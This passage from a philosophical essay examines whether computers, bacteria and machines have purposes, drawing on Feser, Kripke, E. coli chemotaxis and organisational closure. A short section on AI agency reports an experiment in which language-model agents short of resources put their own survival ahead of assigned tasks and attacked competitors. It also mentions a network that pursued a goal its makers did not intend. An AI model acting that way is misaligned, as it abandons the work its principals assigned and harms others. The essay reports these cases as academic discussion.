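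An explanation in terms of voltages and forces therefore avoids the circularity, but only by leaving out which answer is correct. It explains why the calculator showed 5 when its connections came loose just as well as it explains why 125 would otherwise have appeared.

### Feser's return to formal and final causes

Feser accepts Searle's argument but thinks it is incomplete. In *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016), he argues that Searle's objection is unanswerable if nature contains only what the "mechanical philosophy" of Galileo and Descartes allowed. Yet biologists and neuroscientists seem to find real patterns when they describe genomes and brains in computational terms. Feser concludes that nature must contain formal and final causes. A formal cause would be the structure a program keeps across different materials, and a final cause would direct the process toward one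 outcome, so that a departure from it is a bug.

In his book *Aristotle’s revenge*, Feser contrasts a living liana vine with a hammock that Tarzan makes from lianas. The vine tends towards certain activities by nature, whereas the hammock's purpose comes from Tarzan. A calculator's purpose likewise comes from people, but Feser's argument is about brains and genomes, which had no human designer. He also rejects the idea that God programmed the brain the way people program calculators, because the meaning of our thoughts would then be in God's mind and not in ours.

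Feser moves too quickly from patterns to purposes. The pattern in the logic gate is real, and someone with no idea what the gate was for could discover it through repeated interventions. Most reductionists can accept a formal cause in this modest sense. Feser also cites the biologist John Mayfield's remark that algorithms are "goal-oriented" because they must have an outcome, but a marble rolling in a bowl has an outcome without having a goal. Feser's case is stronger if brains can make mistakes in a sense that doesn't depend on an observer, since patterns alone do not supply a standard of correctness. But saying that nature directs the brain at addition and not quaddition just states the fact we wanted explained. Feser would also have to explain how we could find out which of the two the brain was directed at.

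### Whether every cause is directed at its effect

Feser's argument relies on a thesis held by Thomas Aquinas and other medieval scholastic philosophers that an efficient cause regularly produces one effect only because it is directed at that effect. They would say that sunlight must be directed at melting ice, because it melts ice and does not turn it into petrol. This directedness involves no awareness or design. According to a blog post, *Edward Feser on Teleology*, neither Feser nor Aquinas claims to know why there are elliptical orbits, but they take the fact that orbits are always elliptical as a sign of directedness. If they are right, the reductionist cannot replace final causes with efficient ones, because every efficient cause, including the heat that bends a thermostat's strip, already involves a final cause.

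The obvious alternative is that sunlight melts ice because of a law of nature. Feser (2018), in *What is a Law of Nature?*, objects that a law cannot be just a regularity. No lump of gold or uranium-235 is as large as a cubic mile, but this just happens to be true of gold, whereas uranium would undergo a chain reaction long before it got that big. He argues that adding what *would* happen if someone tried to make such lumps doesn't help, because those conditional statements are true only given the laws. He concludes that laws describe the powers of things. His objection is a serious problem for the view that laws are mere regularities, but others take laws to be basic facts about the world, and a basic tendency in each thing doesn't obviously explain more than a basic law does.

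In *Teleological Dispositions*, the philosopher Nick Kroll argues that dispositions are directed at their effects in a teleological sense, and that this explains why statements such as "a fragile vase would break if struck" are usually true. He collects counterexamples to the simpler view that a disposition is just a matter of what would happen in certain conditions. A device attached to a dead wire could make it live the instant anyone touched it with a conductor. The wire would then conduct if touched, although it is not disposed to conduct. David Lewis handles this case by asking what would happen if the wire kept its present internal properties. His solution fails for a poison taken with an antidote, because the poison keeps its properties and the victim survives. We could say that the poison would kill in normal conditions, but this is circular if "normal" means conditions in which poisons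 do what they are disposed to do.

These examples show that dispositions are hard to define by conditionals, but they are weaker evidence for purposes in nature. A chemist who knows how the poison damages cells and how the antidote stops it can predict what happens when someone takes either or both, without deciding which result the poison is "for". A reductionist could accept that poisons have irreducible powers and still deny that a power is anything like a goal.

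Even if the scholastic thesis is true, it doesn't make 125 the right answer. The copper in the calculator exercises its power to conduct electricity whether the connections hold or some have come loose. The parts of the display light up when current reaches them and stay dark when it does not. If each of these causes is directed at its usual effect, then each still reaches its end when the display shows 5. To find a mistake, we need an end that belongs to the calculator as a whole, and Feser and the reductionist agree that a calculator gets that end from people.

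### Functions, designers and ancestors

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who wants computation to be an objective matter, makes functions part of its definition. His 2015 book *Physical Computation* defines a computing system as a mechanism with the function of manipulating its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. Searle's wall does not compute because it has no such function, whereas a calculator does. The calculator miscomputes when it fails to follow its rule, for example by giving 5 for 2 + 2 when its function is to add.

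*A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) questions whether a system can miscompute "other than in the eyes of the observer". Piccinini answers that functions are stable contributions to the goals of organisms, such as survival or, in the case of a calculator, whatever its users want to work out. This makes miscomputation more than a matter of opinion, but he thereby concedes that what a machine computes depends on a purpose. His account is therefore circular unless the most basic goals, such as staying alive, can be explained without computation.

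The designers' intentions provide a standard for judging a calculator's answers. An engineer wanted a machine that added, and customers bought it to add, so 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57. These intentions are efficient causes of the calculator, just as the householder's wish for a warm room is an efficient cause of the thermostat's set point. But an engineer who has never thought about 68 + 57 must have intended plus and not quus, a function that matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's original problem was to explain how a person could have meant one and not the other. Appealing to design therefore explains the calculator's errors only by relying on a standard in the engineer that is still unexplained.

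Natural selection might supply that standard without a designer, through selected effects. Feser, again following Buechner, objects that for any program selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. If our ancestors never counted past 56, adding and quadding would have served them equally well. But selection works on mechanisms, not on abstract functions. If our ancestors survived because of a mechanism that combined numbers column by column, without checking for 57, then a descendant whose mechanism has broken is defective by comparison. An intact mechanism of that type gives 125 for 68 + 57.

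This is the most promising of the replies, because it derives a standard from past efficient causes. It still doesn't fully answer Kripke, since the history also fits the claim that the mechanism's function was only to add numbers below 57, in which case its output of 125 for larger numbers is neither right nor wrong. The training rewards in CoinRun were similarly compatible with both "get the coin" and "go right". Burgess mentions a further proposal, from followers of Lewis, that addition is the correct interpretation because it is a more natural function than the alternatives. He can respond only with an "incredulous stare", and Kripke had already complained that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity.

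The charge of circularity succeeds against anyone who says both that purpose is computation and that computation requires a purpose. A reductionist can avoid it by explaining a machine's behaviour through its causal structure, since this explains why a calculator shows 125 for 68 + 57 without having to establish that 125 is correct. Correctness needs a separate explanation. A shopkeeper whose calculator shows 5 instead can rightly complain that it no longer does what she bought it for, but reductionists have not yet given a complete account of what makes the "+" in her own head mean plus.

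## Bacteria, self-maintenance and purposes of a machine's own

A calculator's makers and users decide what counts as a wrong answer. Nobody designed *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims towards sugar. If finding sugar is its purpose, that purpose did not come from a designer or a user.

### How E. coli climbs a gradient

The cell has six to eight corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* explains that when the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight run lasting about a second on average. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new direction.

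Chance largely determines the new direction, but the cell can change how long it runs before tumbling. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, a tumble becomes less likely. Suppose that a cell moves along a line at 30 micrometres per second, and that its runs last 1.2 seconds on average towards the sugar and 0.9 seconds away from it. One run each way takes it 36 micrometres forward and 27 back, in 2.3 seconds including two tumbles. The cell therefore gains about 4 micrometres per second, and moves a millimetre closer to the sugar in a little over four minutes.

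To do this, the cell must detect that the concentration is rising. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that the concentrations at the two ends of a cell may differ by only 1 part in 10,000 in a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly. At low concentrations there might be only 60 molecules near each end, and random variations of about 13% would hide the difference. They suspected that the cell instead compares concentrations over time as it swims.

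Macnab and Koshland tested this on *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. In a fifth of a second, they moved cells from liquid without serine, an amino acid that attracts them, into liquid with the same concentration of serine everywhere. The cells swam unusually smoothly, as if they were climbing a gradient, and sometimes took as long as five minutes to return to normal. When the researchers suddenly lowered the concentration instead, the cells tumbled repeatedly for several seconds. The cells had no better place to swim to in either case, so a goal ahead of them cannot explain the change in how they swam.

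*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that *E. coli* compares concentrations over about four seconds, weighting the past second positively and the three seconds before it negatively. In a simplified version, the cell subtracts the average concentration over those three seconds from the average over the past second. If the concentration has risen steadily by *a* per second, the average over the past second is 0.5*a* below the present level and the earlier average is 2.5*a* below it, so the difference is 2*a*. The difference is −2*a* if the concentration has fallen at the same rate, and zero if it has not changed.

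*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry. An attractant that binds to the cell's receptors makes an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the cell tumble, so more attractant means fewer tumbles. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, gradually add or remove chemical tags called methyl groups on the receptors. The tags serve as a short-term memory because they reflect recent concentrations. Mutants that lack this system still respond to concentrations from the past second but do not compare them with those from the previous three seconds.

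The chance of a tumble therefore depends on present and past concentrations and on the state of the cell. Sugar further up the gradient has no effect until its molecules reach the receptors. We also can't tell from the goal of finding sugar how well the cell will do. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) describes an estimate by Henry Mattingly and colleagues that only about 1% of the information available at the cell's surface reaches the enzyme that controls tumbling. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used all of this information climbed the gradient a few times faster.

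### Swimming towards a useless chemical

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler published evidence that receptors guide *E. coli* towards chemicals, whether or not those chemicals benefit it. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, he found that the bacteria are attracted to some chemicals they cannot digest and are not attracted to some they digest readily. Certain mutants can still digest a chemical but no longer swim towards it.

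*Bacterial Chemotaxis* adds that metabolism does affect steering in some other species, and perhaps in *E. coli* too. In some cases the cell seems to respond to changes in the reactions that release energy from its food. Such a cell would be less likely to move toward a useless chemical, but it would still respond to its present chemical state rather than to a future benefit.

Simulated swimmers can learn to steer in much the same way. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) compares swimmers that sense only the present concentration with others that also have a short-term memory. A simulated swimmer that does badly gets a lower score, but its program keeps running undamaged. A bacterium that finds no food eventually cannot replace its own parts, including its receptors and flagella. Some biologists and philosophers think this gives the bacterium a purpose that the simulated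 swimmer and the thermostat lack.

### Parts that make one another

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Nahas explains that Kant saw in both organisms and artefacts an intricate order that matter would be very unlikely to form by itself. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, given by its maker or user, while an organism has an intrinsic one, because each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others.

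Kant pointed out that one wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, whereas a tree grows the leaves that keep it alive. He called an organism a natural purpose, an "organised and self-organising being". He thought people have to judge organisms this way, but did not think they could know that nature really has purposes. Modern supporters of the idea want to make it a scientific claim about how organisms work. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* examines their debt to Kant.

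The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the idea a more exact form, which he called "closure to efficient causation". *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) explains that a system is closed in this sense if processes within it produce and maintain everything that acts as an efficient cause in it. It can still take in food and energy from outside.

Montevil and Mossio (2015) state a similar condition in terms of constraints, meaning parts that shape a process without themselves changing while it happens. An enzyme, for example, can drive the same reaction thousands of times before it wears out. Closure exists when constraints depend on one another and help to maintain one another. An imaginary cell with three kinds of part shows how this might work:

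| Part | What it does | What replaces it as it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps the enzymes and their ingredients together | Enzyme A |
| Enzyme A | Turns food into membrane | Enzyme B |
| Enzyme B | Builds new copies of both enzymes | Other copies of enzyme B, as long as the membrane holds |

If enzyme A disappeared, the membrane would decay and the ingredients would drift apart, so enzyme B would have nothing to build with. The parts of a thermostat do not depend on one another in this way. The metal strip controls the gas valve, but neither part can make or repair the other.

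In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that closure gives organisms an intrinsic purpose, because the effects of an organism's activity help determine whether it continues to exist.

### Whether closure is a final cause

The imaginary cell needs only efficient causes. Let b be the number of copies of enzyme B, p the number of new copies that each one builds per hour, and L the average number of hours that a copy lasts. Then

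db/dt = (p − 1/L)b.

Suppose L is 10 hours. If food is plentiful and each copy builds another every 8 hours, the number grows by about 2.5% an hour. If food is scarce and this takes 12 hours, the number shrinks by about 1.7% an hour, and eventually the cell fails. Swimming to richer food can therefore save the cell by raising p. But the equation gives each change from present conditions and does not include survival as an end. The apparent circularity also disappears when we follow the order of events, as it did for the toilet tank, because earlier copies of enzyme B built the ones that exist now.

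López-Díaz and Gershenson would not object to this. They define a final cause as the contribution a part makes to the continued existence of the organisation that makes the part possible, and they deny that Aristotle's causes are "four additional forces or substances". A reductionist can accept final causes in this sense. They do object that a description of what each enzyme does may leave out how the cell keeps producing that enzyme. This objection is fair, but we can complete the description by adding more efficient causes.

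Closure might still supply the standard of success and failure that the thermostat lacked. Unlike selected effects, closure does not require ancestors, so the enzymes of a bacterium assembled by lightning would have functions as soon as they began to maintain one another. A bacterium that used up its energy chasing a useless chemical would be making a mistake by the standard of its own survival.

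A candle flame makes this standard harder to defend. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so the flame also helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist, yet it does not fail at anything when it goes out. Mossio and Bich require a network of mutually dependent constraints and acknowledge that simpler self-maintaining systems are controversial. If a system has several parts, we can at least say which one broke down and what it had contributed. It is less clear why having more parts should make the end of the whole system a failure, since Bedau's pendulums did not acquire a goal just by becoming more complicated.

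Another difficulty is that some behaviour has a goal but does not help the animal survive. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. Defenders of closure can reply that the organisation being maintained includes the next generation, but their explanation then looks much more like one based on natural selection.

Nahas also finds closure too narrow. He thinks that it helps explain how a physical system can have an intrinsic purpose, but that it limits what can be explained by purpose. He prefers an "ecological" account, in which an organism is an agent that pursues a way of life through many activities over its life cycle. Spawning easily counts as part of a salmon's way of life. But he recognises that this account may not specify clearly enough which systems it applies to. A lake also goes through a regular yearly cycle, and the account has to exclude it without just assuming that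 lakes are not agents.

Nahas argues more broadly that the cyberneticists got the order of explanation backwards when they modelled organisms on artefacts, because an artefact has a function only through its part in some agent's activity. This dependence on agents is plausible for the number on a thermostat's dial. Nahas also holds that explanations by purpose cannot be reduced to causal ones, but this does not follow, because artefacts may depend on agents for their functions even if efficient causes fully explain the agents.

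### Arguments that AI systems are not agents

Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares living systems with algorithms and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become them. Soto reaches a slightly weaker conclusion in the journal *Organisms*, that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal intrinsic agency. Organisms have to find food, avoid being eaten and make their own chemical components. On this view, any agency a machine seems to have reflects that of its makers.

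The CoinRun network, which ignored the coin its makers wanted it to get, is a counterexample to that last claim, at least if "reflects" means that the machine's goals are its makers' goals.

Some other arguments against AI agency would also exclude bacteria. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) objects that AI agents work only on external inputs and cannot refuse to generate a response. A bacterium cannot refuse to tumble either, once enough of its CheY carries phosphate. It keeps running and tumbling when nothing stimulates it, but a program can also keep a language model acting without new instructions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) follows the tradition of explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and suggests that AI agents lack genuine agency because they are not known to have such mental states. *E. coli* is not known to have them either, so anyone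 who thinks that bacteria are agents needs a different argument against AI agency.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) counts bacteria and Venus flytraps as agents because lasting internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour. It suggests that engineered systems may have to learn by interacting with the physical world, not just from fixed data, to have this kind of agency. But it accepts that this might not be enough to give a machine an objective of its own.

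Chai and Railton (2026) define agency more broadly, as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and say that AI development increasingly draws on this capacity. *Against Coercion* (2026) sets out five functional criteria and holds that future AI systems that met them would be genuine agents. The first is self-preservation, a drive to keep the system running.

Some language models already behave in this way in simulations. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) recalls an experiment in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. But these agents do not have closure. A simulated agent "dies" when a rule in the program removes it, while the model's weights and the chips it runs on stay the same. The imaginary cell, by contrast, maintains itself without any representation of survival.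 A system can therefore try to survive without producing its own parts, and vice versa.

### A machine that makes its own parts

A robot that replaces its worn wheel with a spare repairs itself, but it does not have closure, because a factory elsewhere made the wheel. At a hypothetical remote site, robots mine ore and make solar panels, motors, computer chips and machine tools, which they use to repair old robots and build new ones. The site takes in only sunlight and raw materials. It satisfies Rosen's condition as stated above, which does not mention cells or carbon.

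López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a non-living system could in principle be an agent, though they say that people still provide most of the repair and the goals of conventional machines. Besides closure, they require an agent to have standards tied to its own survival and to use internal predictions to guide its actions. To show that a system uses such predictions, researchers would have to show both that an internal state predicts what will happen and that changing it alters what the system does. The experiments on planning in neural networks similarly combined probes and interventions.

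Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is highly unlikely. No existing machine comes close to the imaginary site, though López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss partial cases. In 2025 Katla and colleagues described synthetic polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not consider the bubbles agents, because reproducing is not the same as acting on a prediction. They treat xenobots, small constructs built from living cells, as a test of the boundary between organisms and machines. Biologists still cannot build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

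Suppose one of the robots at the site looks for iron by comparing its latest reading with earlier ones, as *E. coli* does with sugar. A mining company could run an identical robot with the same program and pay mechanics to maintain it. On the same ground, the two robots would turn in the same places. Closure might explain why the first robot's successors were still working a century after the people had left, but we would not need it to explain why the robot turned at a particular place.

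### Whether an implanted goal is a lesser goal

The imaginary site could have goals of its own even though engineers would have started it. *E. coli* did not choose to pursue sugar either. It inherited its receptors from ancestors that left more offspring because they had them. The engineers had intentions and natural selection did not, but this is a difference in how the goals arose. Barry's hypnotised woman also had a goal, although someone else had given it to her.

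Defenders of intrinsic purpose may answer that the test is whether pursuing the goal keeps the system in existence. This is a better criterion, but it does not always match the distinction between goals that come from inside the system and goals that come from outside it. A programmer can give a robot the goal of finding a charging socket, which keeps it running. If engineers altered the receptors of *E. coli* so that it followed a pollutant it could not digest, the bacterium would still make and maintain its own parts, but its new goal would come from people and do it no good.

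The altered bacterium would swim straight for longer when the concentration of the pollutant rose, just as an ordinary one does with sugar. It might follow the pollutant away from food and starve. To predict its path, a biologist would need to know about its receptors, its chemical memory and the concentrations it had met, but not whether the receptors had evolved or been engineered.
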